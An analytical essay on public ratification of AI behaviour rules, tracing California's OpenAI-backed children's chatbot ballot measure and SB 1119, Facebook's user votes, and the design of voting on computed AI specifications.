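Common Sense gave up the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. It also gave up some of families' right to sue. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* describes this as a change from private lawsuits to enforcement by the state attorney general, but the text that OpenAI's lawyers filed, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), still allowed some private lawsuits. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, which made up most of the measure. People kept their right to sue over breaches of California's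 existing chatbot rules, and a family could still bring an individual claim for actual harm under other state laws.

The official summary, the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), lists the measure's safeguards and mentions "Attorney General enforcement and civil penalties". It does not mention that nobody else could enforce the new duties, or how hard it would be to change the law later.

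### The groups left out

Other child-safety groups had been lobbying alongside Common Sense for stronger laws. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that John Bennett, who directs one of these groups, told the broadcaster KQED that his first concern was that Common Sense had negotiated alone with OpenAI. In a letter to legislators on 4 February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) set out eight objections on behalf of eight organisations.

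They objected most to the definition of "severe harm", which covered only significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. It would not have covered a child whom a chatbot left deeply distressed but physically unhurt. The measure separately required steps against content that encouraged eating disorders or emotional dependence, but its risk assessments concerned only severe harm, so companies would not have had to look for other kinds of psychological damage.

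Bennett and colleagues also warned that the measure appeared to block class actions over any harm that AI causes to children. The filed text is ambiguous because it preserves the claims of a child "acting in an individual capacity and not as a class representative" but does not expressly ban other claims. Companies would probably have asked the courts to read it as a ban on class actions.

One of the letter's objections does not match the filing. According to the letter, a company would have to alert parents only if it determined that a child "will" suffer severe harm, which would require certainty. The filed text required an alert when a child's account showed "a material risk" of such harm. The letter's objection to an exception had a better basis, since the exception let the company withhold the alert if it reasonably believed that telling the parents was not in the child's best interest.

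The last objection was that the measure would be hard to update. Changes would have to further the measure's purposes and would need the governor's signature and two-thirds of each house of the legislature, while most bills need only a simple majority in each house. The bargainers could reply that California's default rule is stricter, because the legislature can't change a voter-approved statute without another popular vote unless the statute allows it. But legislators who wanted stronger rules could have amended an ordinary law more easily, and the companies could have blocked changes to the measure with the support of just over a third of either house.

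In March a wider coalition urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined, quotes the coalition's letter: "A company with this record does not get to write the rules". OpenAI could have replied that voters would have the final say. That reasonably answers the charge that two organisations were making law by themselves, but it doesn't help people who wanted terms that were never going to be on the ballot.

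### Statute or constitutional amendment

News reports disagreed about what kind of law the measure would create. CalMatters reported that it would amend the state constitution and needed 874,641 signatures to reach the ballot, while LAist gave the requirement as 546,651. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written California's existing chatbot law, objected that a constitutional amendment would be needlessly hard to revise.

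The measure was a statute. The filing amends a chapter of the Business and Professions Code, not the constitution. The Attorney General of California labelled it an "initiative statute", and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) called it a "proposed statutory initiative". Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* explains that a statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes in the last election for governor, or 546,651 signatures. A constitutional amendment needs 8%.

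The mistake made the measure look more permanent than it was. Only another popular vote could have changed a constitutional amendment, but two-thirds of the legislature could have changed this statute. Padilla's objection still applied, although the barrier to changing the measure was lower.

### From the ballot to the legislature

After Common Sense met the opposing groups in February, the campaign put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature, according to *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, an encyclopedia article about the campaign committee. Steyer had said from the start that he preferred that legislators act quickly, which would save the cost of a ballot campaign. By late March he was praising new legislation from Padilla and Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks (Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI*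 (2026)).

Their Senate Bill 1119 had four committee hearings between April and July. The recordings listed in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) total 75 minutes, so most of the bargaining must have happened elsewhere. Wicks said the authors had negotiated with stakeholders for months. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

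Legislators changed the bill on 28 August, the Friday before its final votes. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reports that one change narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to Newsom that week, although a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. In a letter dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) told the governor that it strongly supported the bill. Nothing on the public record shows that the company obtained the late changes.

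The ballot measure may have given legislators a reason to act, since voters could have left them little control over the subject. But legislators had already passed one bill on children's chatbots before anyone filed a measure, and they might have passed another anyway.

### The bargained text and the law

The table compares the filed measure with the final text of the bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

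| | Bargained measure | Senate Bill 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Consumer systems that mainly simulate conversation, with exceptions | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions |
| Harms to assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, grave intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination |
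| Age checks | Companies may rely on their own estimates | Companies use age checks set by state law or protect every user as a child |
| Time limits | Parents can set them | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Romance | Measures against sexual role-play and romantic role-play that interferes with real relationships | Measures against any show of romantic interest |
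| Risk of self-harm | Alert to a linked parent if the risk is material, with an exception for the child's best interest | Alert to a linked parent or direct access to a crisis line, if the threat is credible and imminent |
| Sale of children's data | Allowed with a parent's consent | Banned |
| Independent audits | Every year | Usually every two years, starting by 2029; companies with revenue below $500 million exempt until 2032 |
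| Enforcement of new duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general, local prosecutors and, for some duties, harmed children and their parents |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of each house, and only to further the measure's purposes | Simple majority |

The law gave the excluded groups much of what they had asked for, including a broader definition of harm and a right for families to sue. It is also clearer than the measure about penalties. Under the law, a company that negligently left out a safeguard, affecting 10,000 children, could owe up to $50 million. Under the measure, the maximum might have been $1,000 or $10 million, depending on whether a court counted one violation or 10,000.

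The bargained text was stricter than the law in some places. It would have required audits twice as often and sent the full reports to the attorney general, who under the law receives a summary and must have cause to request the rest. It would also have required alerts to parents at a lower level of risk, whereas the law lets a company offer the child a crisis line instead. The law also limits the right to sue, which covers duties such as crisis response, default settings and harmful outputs. A family that sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress.

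OpenAI eventually supported a law that was tougher on it overall than the deal it had made with Common Sense. One likely reason is that the legislature, unlike Common Sense, did not need the company's agreement. Unlike a foreign government, which can abandon a trade treaty that Congress has amended, a company must obey California law to keep serving Californians. By late August, OpenAI had also launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with many similar safeguards, so the law would have been easier for it to follow.

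Californians never voted on the measure, so its history does not show that legislators produce better AI rules than voters do. Steyer said that polls showed overwhelming support for stronger protections for children, but the voters polled had not necessarily heard the arguments about class actions or the two-thirds rule. The bill's history does show that people left out of a private bargain can still improve its terms if someone can amend them, which voters could not have done.

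### Facebook's user votes

Technology companies have rarely asked their users to ratify rules. The largest attempt was Facebook's, which concerned terms of service and privacy, not AI. In February 2009, many users protested when the company changed its terms because the new wording seemed to give it permanent rights over their photos and messages. Facebook restored the old terms, published new drafts for comment, and in April let users choose between the drafts and the old terms. About 666,000 people voted, and 74% chose the drafts.

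Facebook then adopted rules that required a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change. The result was binding only if more than 30% of active users took part, and was otherwise advisory. The company held two more votes in 2012, and users opposed its proposals both times.

| Vote | Votes cast | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 666,000 | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
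| June 2012 | about 343,000 | 87% against the new terms | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | about 669,000 | 88% against the new terms | Adopted them and ended the votes |

By December 2012, Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed about 300 million votes. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted, and those who did rejected the proposals, including one to abolish the voting system.

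Facebook's turnout rule had the opposite effect from the quorums in peace referendums, which can reward opponents for staying at home. A low turnout left Facebook free to make the change it had proposed, so opponents had to persuade hundreds of millions of people to vote, while supporters could ignore the ballot.

Without the threshold, about 589,000 No votes would have decided the terms for a billion people in December 2012. The voters were self-selected, and most were probably unusually interested in privacy, so the 88% No vote is weak evidence of what other users wanted.

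Facebook's users also had no representatives when the rules were drafted. They could comment, but the company decided what to change, and nobody could reject a draft on their behalf. SAG-AFTRA's members had a negotiating committee and could go on strike, which gave studios a reason to care about their approval before the ballot opened. Turnout alone does not distinguish the two systems well, since the vote on the actors' 2026 contract would also have missed Facebook's 30% threshold.

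## How an approval vote would fit into the aggregation of an AI specification

Actors and Facebook users voted on texts that people had drafted. A computed safety specification would require more steps before a vote. Researchers would collect people's preferences, model what each group stands to gain or lose, compute the specification, and check that the AI system meets it. Voters would accept or reject the specification only after that check.

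No developer appears to have carried out all five steps, so any account of how they would fit together is analysis rather than observation. Published research offers fairly good support for collecting preferences and computing a rule from them, but weaker support for the modelling and checking steps. Nobody seems to have tried the vote.

### Collecting preferences

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, then trained a model on the public's version. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's own constitution, accepts that the experiment proved public participation feasible but argues that legitimate rules need democratic authorisation.

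OpenAI consulted a similar number of people to revise rules already in force. In *Collective alignment* (2025), participants in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model's ranking based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. Where they disagreed, a researcher or a reasoning model proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some and postponed or rejected others. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, who may have meant something else. Asking them would have been a small step towards ratification.

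### Measuring gains and losses

Rankings can show which answer is popular, but they don't measure how much each party gains, which a Nash product depends on. A household that slightly prefers the 1-hour blackout cap would rank the caps the same way as a household that needs that cap to keep a ventilator running.

Researchers can learn something about strength of preference from inconsistency, because people choose less reliably between options they value almost equally. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study methods that ask each person for one comparison. Let utility run from 0 to 1, and let β measure how reliably people pick the better option. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds what any such method can guarantee by a factor of

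(β/2) × (eᵝ + 1) / (eᵝ − 1).

If β is 2, people choose the best possible outcome over the worst 88% of the time, and the factor is 1.3. If β is 10, they almost always choose the best, but the factor is 5. People who always choose correctly reveal the order of their preferences but not the strength.

Asking for ratings is more direct. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) had participants rate criteria for a good chatbot answer from −10 to 10 and used the ratings to score new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. The scores are therefore useful for estimating the crowd's average preference but less useful for predicting a vote, which depends on how many individuals gain and how many lose.

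People may also exaggerate if they know how researchers will use their answers. In the earlier power-grid example, honest answers led to the 5-hour cap. If households claim gains of 8, 1 and 0 from the three caps instead of 8, 6 and 1, the products become 8, 5 and 0, and households get the 1-hour cap, their favourite. A ratifying vote would not correct this, since factories still gain 1 from that cap and have no reason to vote No.

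*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that people cannot gain by misreporting if they vote separately on each choice the system will face, because a strong preference then counts no more than a mild one. But this discards the strength of people's preferences, which is needed to compute a Nash product.

### Computing the text and checking the system

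Once researchers have the gains, they still have to choose an aggregation rule. As an alternative to the Nash product, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Engineers can also train a neural network to aggregate, but An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that such a network may seem to reward honest answers during training and then fail a more thorough test. Voters would have reason to ask for evidence about the aggregation procedure as well as the AI system.

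Today, developers mostly use tests to check whether a language model follows its specification. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. A formal proof would be stronger, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a certificate covers only what the specification covers, and that people may expect it to guarantee more safety than that.

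Voters need these results before they vote. Suppose a system is worth 1 point to a voter when it follows the specification and −10 points when it does not. At 87% compliance, its expected value to her is 0.87 − 1.30 = −0.43, so she should reject a specification that she would accept if the system always followed it.

### When a vote would change nothing

Under ideal conditions, a Nash solution would always win its vote, which would make the vote redundant as a way of choosing a specification. Suppose that:

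- every voter has a separate factor in the Nash product;
- researchers have measured every voter's utility correctly;
- a No vote would leave every voter at the disagreement point used in the calculation.

By definition, the Nash solution is chosen from the specifications that every voter values at least as much as having no agreement. Since a voter also gets the no-agreement outcome if the specification is rejected, voting Yes never leaves her worse off. If indifferent voters vote Yes, the specification passes unanimously, whatever majority the rules require.

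The argument requires that at least one specification leave nobody worse off. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a Nash bargaining problem. Keeping the existing arrangements would usually satisfy it.

The argument also holds for bargaining solutions that do not multiply gains. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two well-known ones. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Neither leaves anyone below the disagreement point, so their results would also pass an approval vote.

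The requirement that nobody lose matters, and a programmer could easily leave it out. A program that only multiplies the parties' gains would rank a text that gives two parties −5 and −6, for a product of 30, above a text that gives them 4 and 5, for a product of 20.

A unanimous vote could still be valuable as permission, because the voters themselves would have accepted the text. But it could affect the text's content only if one of the conditions fails.

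### A high average and a lost vote

A real calculation would probably use a few large groups, and people within a group may differ. Suppose Group 1 has 60% of the voters and Group 2 has 40%, and researchers compute a specification with these effects.

| | Share of all voters | Gain or loss | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, those who gain (40% of the group) | 24% | +8 | Yes |
| Group 1, the rest | 36% | −2 | No |
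| Group 2, those who gain (45% of the group) | 18% | +10 | Yes |
| Group 2, the rest | 22% | −2 | No |

Group 1 gains 2 points on average and Group 2 gains 3.4, so the Nash product of the group averages is 6.8. The average gain across all voters is 2.56. Yet only 42% vote Yes, and the specification fails. An alternative that gives everyone 1 point would pass unanimously, but its Nash product and average gain would both be only 1.

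It is debatable whether the voters were right to reject the first text. The 58% who voted No would each have lost 2, while the others would have gained almost 9 on average. A majority vote ignores the size of these gains and losses. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) suggests that a society aiming to maximise total welfare should consider requiring a larger majority for change when people are already well off. However, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for aligning AI with a varied population.

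How often averages and majorities conflict seems to depend on the subject. Dong and colleagues tested a rule that accepts an option if its average utility exceeds voters' average threshold for approval. They built 60 simulated elections from 301 people's views on who should receive a donated kidney. In 41 of these elections, the rule accepted at least one option that fewer than half of the voters approved. The least popular option it accepted typically had about 48% approval, just short of a majority. In 319 elections over chatbot answers, this happened only 9 times.

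Researchers could divide the voters more finely, giving the winners and losers in each group their own factors in the Nash product. The Nash solution would then exclude the first specification, because two of the four factors would be negative. But researchers might not notice that the groups are divided. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that alignment datasets filter out examples on which people disagree.

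Brodkey and colleagues' method can handle many overlapping groups. In a test based on human ratings of four coffees, the best single policy for the worst-served group was 1.28 times as good for that group as a standard method's policy, but only 1.08 times as good as the policy from their method. But the method guarantees results only for each group's average, so individual members can still lose. It also gives different groups different answers, which is possible with a chatbot but not with a power grid.

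### Missing groups, wrong estimates and other fallbacks

If researchers left out a group, a vote protects it only if enough of its members can vote. The majority can outvote a small group, and people in another country might have no vote even if a failure of the system would harm them.

Errors in the estimates are most dangerous when they all run in the same direction. Take the text that should give everyone 1 point. If the true gains follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of voters would lose, but the text would still pass with 84%. If researchers have instead overestimated everyone's gain by 1.5 points, perhaps because they never asked whether people wanted an AI system running the grid at all, every voter would lose half a point and the text would get no votes.

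According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, designers usually leave the fallback implicit, so voters may have a different one in mind. Like the union members in the earlier example, they may reject a text that would benefit them because they hope for a better one. Or they may accept a text that harms them because rejecting it would now be worse, for example if the company has already dismissed the grid's human operators.

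### The acceptance constraint

Designers who expect a vote could include it in the calculation. With k groups, they would choose the specification x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₖ(x) − dₖ)

subject to the acceptance constraint

Pr[Y(x) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here each u is a group's average utility, Y(x) is the Yes share, τ is the share needed to pass, and δ is the risk of defeat that the designers will tolerate. If half the votes are enough and the designers will tolerate a one-in-ten risk, τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The probability has to account for everything they are unsure of, including people's preferences, turnout and the campaign.

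The closest published precedent comes from outside AI. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) models a policy as a set of separate yes-or-no decisions. Each voter supports the policy if she agrees with more than half of the decisions. A policy that follows the majority on every decision can still lose the vote, a result known as Anscombe's paradox, which the paper illustrates with five voters.

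| Voter | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | Against | Against |
| B | Against | For | Against |
| C | Against | Against | For |
| D | For | For | For |
| E | For | For | For |

Each clause wins three to two, but A, B and C each dislike two of the three clauses, so a text with all three loses three to two. If the designers drop clause 3, everyone except C agrees with at least two of the three decisions, and the text passes four to one.

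Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that designers can always avoid defeat by reversing fewer than half of the majority's decisions, so at most 10 out of 21. Designers can find such a text fairly quickly, but checking whether fewer reversals would be enough is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to answer quickly for every long text. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) measures how much is lost by requiring a text to have majority support. In the two-group example, if the two texts are the only options, the average voter loses 1.56 points under this requirement.

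Designers can sometimes satisfy the constraint with a much smaller sacrifice and without helping most of the people who lose. Suppose the two-group example has 100 voters and rebates can move gains from one person to another. Moving 27 points from the winners to nine of the losers, 3 points each, raises the Yes vote to 51 and leaves the overall average at 2.56. The other 49 voters still lose 2 points each. The winners gain 372 points in total, so they could compensate all 58 losers with 3 points each, or 174 points, but the constraint gives designers no reason to arrange this.

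Dong and colleagues found a similar weakness in majority approval. In 37 of the 60 kidney elections, it accepted an option that, by their standard, a united minority should have been able to veto. They propose a rule that requires majority approval and gives each minority a veto that grows with its size. Among 100 voters, 20 who agree could block up to a quarter of the options, and 50 could block all of them. Designers could add such a veto to the acceptance constraint, though more protection for minorities would leave fewer texts to choose from.

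### Estimating the chance of a Yes

Designers could show the text to a random sample of voters and ask how they would vote. *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (2022) uses a standard error bound, under which a sample of ln(2/α) / (2ε²) people is enough to estimate a share to within ε with probability at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence, that is about 2,050 people for a margin of three percentage points and 18,400 for one point.

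If 1,000 people take part in the survey, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so designers who want to be 90% sure of winning half the votes need about 52% support. But people may also change their minds before the ballot or fail to vote. The Yes side lost Colombia's plebiscite after polls had put it well ahead. If such changes add an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the required support in the survey rises to 56.7%. Surveying 100,000 people would lower that figure only to 56.4%, so designers would probably learn more from studying how opinion moved in earlier campaigns.

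### Texts written to win the forecast

Surveys become less reliable when designers use them to choose the text. Suppose designers draft 200 versions, each with true support of 49%, and test each on a separate sample of 1,000 people. By chance alone, the best result will probably be about 53%, enough to pass the 52% test. Designers should therefore retest the winning version on a new sample.

*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) examines online tools that recommend candidates to Swiss voters by comparing their answers to a questionnaire. In the study, a program adjusted an artificial candidate's answers so that a tool would recommend it to as many voters as possible. In almost every canton, the artificial candidate appeared in more than half of the lists of top recommendations, beating every real candidate. The program did nearly as well with data on only 1% of the voters. Designers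 could deliberately tune a specification to a model of the electorate in much the same way, putting benefits in the clauses that voters notice and drawbacks in the others.

The designers could also keep the text as it is and change what voters learn about it. *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (2015) develops algorithms for choosing what information to reveal so as to maximise the chance of a majority Yes. A misleading summary could satisfy the acceptance constraint as well as a better specification could. The designers should therefore not write the ballot summary or run the survey used to decide whether the text is ready for a vote.

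### Real and simulated bargaining

Simulation could replace the survey, or even the bargaining. The Habermas Machine, a tool for finding statements a group can endorse, already selects text by predicted votes. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, one language model drafts perhaps 32 statements from the members' written opinions. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the tool returns the winner of this simulated election. Real people then criticise the winning statement, and the tool revises it. *Habermolt* (2026) delegates more of the work to each user's AI agent, which ranks the statements and sometimes writes new ones.

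*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements, but argues that people must also be able to trace and contest how a tool has represented them.

Simulated voters are a risky substitute for a survey because they tend to be too similar to one another. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites research in which simulated answers could match a population's averages but varied much less than real ones. In the two-group example, suppose the simulated members of each group had the right average but only 40% of the real spread. The losers in Group 1 would then appear to gain 0.4 points and those in Group 2 would appear to gain 1.24, so the simulation would predict a unanimous Yes for a text that 58% of voters reject. Simulations can also err in the other direction. *AI Alignment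 for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes some that exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

It is also unclear what a simulated bargain should imitate. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that real negotiators fix on early offers and often accept a deal before looking for a better one. A faithful simulation would copy these mistakes, but one without them might reach terms that the real parties never would have. Similar results do not settle the question, since *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model, could gain as much as people in a bargaining game while bargaining differently.

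Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach the colleague. Models that simulated a bargain between the people affected gave almost perfect answers. But the researchers had decided the correct answers themselves, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers, not with the people affected.

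Levine and colleagues consider actual bargaining especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. For other cases, they suggest that AI systems could argue for different stakeholders while a human committee accepts or rejects the resulting bargains. The committee could catch deals that leave the people represented worse off than no deal, a failure that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) looks for in AI negotiators. A committee could also review dozens of drafts in the time it takes to organise one public vote, so designers might use it to reject bad drafts and ask the electorate to vote only on the final one.

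## What the approval would cover, and for how long

A ballot on the final draft of an AI specification could present voters with a plain-language text, the formal specification, the aggregation procedure that produced it, or a record of how the system behaved in tests. Nobody has yet had to choose between these. The closest precedent is a pair of Swiss votes on electronic identity, in 2021 and 2025, and even there a Yes vote left many questions open.

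### Four things to put on a ballot

| On the ballot | What a voter can judge | What a Yes would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language text | Whether the aims and main limits seem right | The aims, but not the definitions or numbers behind them |
| Formal specification | A few headline numbers, and the rest only with expert help | The exact rule, but not the estimates that engineers feed into it |
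| Aggregation procedure | Whether it seems to treat people fairly | The method, but not its results |
| Record of tested behaviour | Whether the system acted well in cases the voter can read | Nothing beyond those cases, unless the law requires later versions to match them |

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish deciding what an AI system's rules should be from getting the system to follow them. A vote to approve a plain-language text deals only with the first task, and only in outline. A formal specification would leave engineers much less freedom, but most voters would have to trust someone else's explanation of what it means.

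Voters might find an aggregation procedure fair and still be surprised by what it produces. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard way of learning from human ratings is sensitive to near-duplicates because it resembles a Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. With one point for each first choice, A wins by 60 to 40. An engineer then adds a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, A gets 120 points and B gets 140. B now wins, although nobody changed their mind about A or B. Voters who approved the procedure would have approved either result, unless the text they ratified also fixed how engineers pick the options.

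Halpern and colleagues note that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it formally, which is a good reason to show voters real cases. But tests cover only a small part of what a system will do. If a system makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, testers can be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. Over a million cases a year, it could still make almost 1,000 serious mistakes.

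A ballot could combine these forms, with a plain-language text for voters to read, the formal specification attached and the test results published beforehand. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the plain text or the specification prevails if the two conflict. The plain text should probably prevail because it is what voters understood, even though a verifier's proof covers only the specification.

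### One rule and two formulas

The translation gap is the difference between a rule in ordinary words and the formula engineers write to carry it out. Consider the rule "do not help cause serious harm", applied to a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Let p be the chance of serious harm if the system accepts an order, and q the chance if it refuses. Two formulas seem like reasonable readings of the rule:

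- refuse if p is above 1 in 10,000;
- refuse if p − q is above 1 in 10,000.

Suppose p is 3 in 10,000 for one order. A refused customer would probably try another supplier, so q is 2.5 in 10,000. A system that limits p refuses the order, but one that limits p − q accepts it, because accepting adds only 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk.

Limiting the difference can fail badly if every supplier does it, even though it looks sensible for one. Each would accept an order because another supplier would have accepted it, even if the risk would fall almost to zero if they all refused. Limiting p alone can make the system refuse an order when refusing is more dangerous. This would happen if a laboratory needed a sequence to make a vaccine during an outbreak, and p was 2 in 10,000 but q was 50 in 10,000 because a delay would probably lead to deaths.

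Most voters could approve the sentence without realising that it contained this choice. Someone also has to define "serious harm", and the drafters of California's measure on children's chatbots counted only physical injury. Officials could make such choices clearer to voters by printing a few contested cases in the voters' guide, with the decision the system would make in each.

### Where the ambiguity goes

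Northern Ireland's negotiators won votes with wording on disarmament that each side could read in its own way. Drafters of a formula have less room for ambiguity, because the formula has to produce a decision on every order. A vague ban on orders with "unacceptable risk" might pass even if no single numerical limit could, because some supporters want a strict limit and others a much looser one.

But precision moves much of the ambiguity into definitions and the world model, which supplies the estimates of p and q. If engineers lower their estimate of p for a type of order from 3 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000, the system will start accepting orders it used to refuse, even though the approved text hasn't changed. The new estimate may be better, but voters who approved the limit had no say in it.

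This kind of ambiguity seems worse than Northern Ireland's, where the parties at least knew what they had left open. Drafters could make the ambiguity visible by listing the most important estimates and naming who may revise them. Voters could then decide how much risk to accept and leave the estimates to specialists.

### Checking that the approved rules are the ones in use

Before the vote, officials could publish the specification and its hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character would almost certainly change the hash, so anyone could later check that the official file was still the approved one.

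A matching hash would not show that the system was using that file, so inspectors would need access to the machines, or chips that sign a record of the software they have loaded. Inspectors could also repeat the tests from before the vote and add cases the developer had not seen.

For a language model, inspectors would have to check the training settings too. In the idealised form of training that Halpern and colleagues describe, one setting controls how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.5. When choosing between them, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time at a setting of 1 and more than 99% of the time at a setting of 10. The same approved preferences could therefore lead to noticeably different behaviour.

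### Which changes need a new vote

Voters would soon stop paying attention if they had to approve every edit, but the original vote would mean little if engineers could edit freely. An edit's importance is better judged by how many decisions it changes than by its length, since moving a decimal point can matter more than rewriting a thousand lines of code.

Suppose the law lists 10,000 sample orders and requires a new vote once the system decides more than 100 of them differently from the approved version. An update that changes 60 decisions needs no vote. If the next update changes another 60, the total reaches 120 and a vote is due. Each update has to be compared with the approved version, because if engineers only had to compare it with the previous update, they could eventually change every decision without a vote. Some cases matter too much for a simple count, so the law could also require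 a vote before the system accepts any order for a known pathogen that it used to refuse.

Regulators would need to fix dangerous flaws faster than any electorate could vote. They could act at once, with each fix lapsing after six months unless voters or legislators approve it. The vaccine order shows that a tighter rule isn't always safer, so letting regulators tighten the rules but never loosen them could block some needed fixes. Alternatively, a large legislative majority could make changes, as California's measure would have allowed with a two-thirds vote.

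### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a new decision even if nobody has proposed a change. Frequent votes let voters correct errors sooner, but they cost money, take up attention, and make it harder for people to plan around the rules.

Suppose each vote costs the public K, new flaws appear at a rate of λ a year, and each flaw costs c a year until the next vote removes it. With a vote every T years, a flaw lasts T/2 years on average, so the yearly cost is

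K/T + λcT/2.

Suppose each vote imposes a burden of K points, λ new flaws appear each year, and each flaw does c points of harm a year until the next vote. The average yearly total of burden and harm is lowest when votes are T = √(2K/(λc)) years apart. If a vote imposes a burden of 4 points, a flaw does 1 point of harm a year and a new flaw appears every two years, the best interval is 4 years. If flaws appear four times as often, it is 2 years.

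The calculation optimistically assumes that voters remove every flaw and add none. It still suggests that rapid technical change justifies more frequent votes, though not in proportion to the speed of the change. If regulators can fix urgent flaws between votes, voters have fewer left to correct and the votes can be further apart.

An expiry date can also shift bargaining power. If the company's own rules apply once a specification expires, the company can gain by delaying a renewal. If the system instead has to shut down at expiry, people who depend on it may accept almost any renewal terms.

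### The default after a No

The same problem arises immediately if voters reject a specification. Suppose the outcomes are worth these amounts to a company and to the public.

| | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed specification | 5 | 4 |
| Company's own rules | 8 | 1 |
| System shut down | 0 | 0 |

If the company's own rules apply after a No, the company gains 3 points when the specification loses, so it would have little reason to help the Yes campaign or to negotiate seriously. If a No shuts the system down, the company has a strong reason to reach an agreement that can pass. But the public would then also accept a much worse text, since any text worth more than 0 to the public would be better than a shutdown.

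For a system already in use, a reasonable compromise is to keep its last approved specification for a fixed period and forbid new uses until another vote. A new system has no approved specification to fall back on, so not launching it is usually safer. People lose less by waiting for a system they have never relied on than by losing one that runs their power grid.

The drafters also need to know why people voted No. Some may have found the limit too strict, some may have found it too loose, and some may not want an AI system to do the job at all. If the first two groups are equally large, moving the limit could lose as many votes as it gains. Researchers can test different versions on random samples before the vote and survey voters afterwards, although people may repeat a campaign slogan when asked for their reasons.

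### Switzerland's electronic identity law

On 7 March 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law that would have created an electronic identity, or e-ID, for proving who someone is online. Their reason was unusually clear. They objected that private companies would usually have issued the e-IDs, although the state would have checked people's identities. *Mangelndes Vertrauen in private Lösung bringt die E-ID zum Absturz* (Frick, 2022) recounts that more than 80% of respondents to a survey by the law's opponents wanted the state to issue them. Parliament kept the private model anyway, and the lower house passed the law by 144 votes to 51. In the referendum, 64.4% voted No, and the law lost in every canton.

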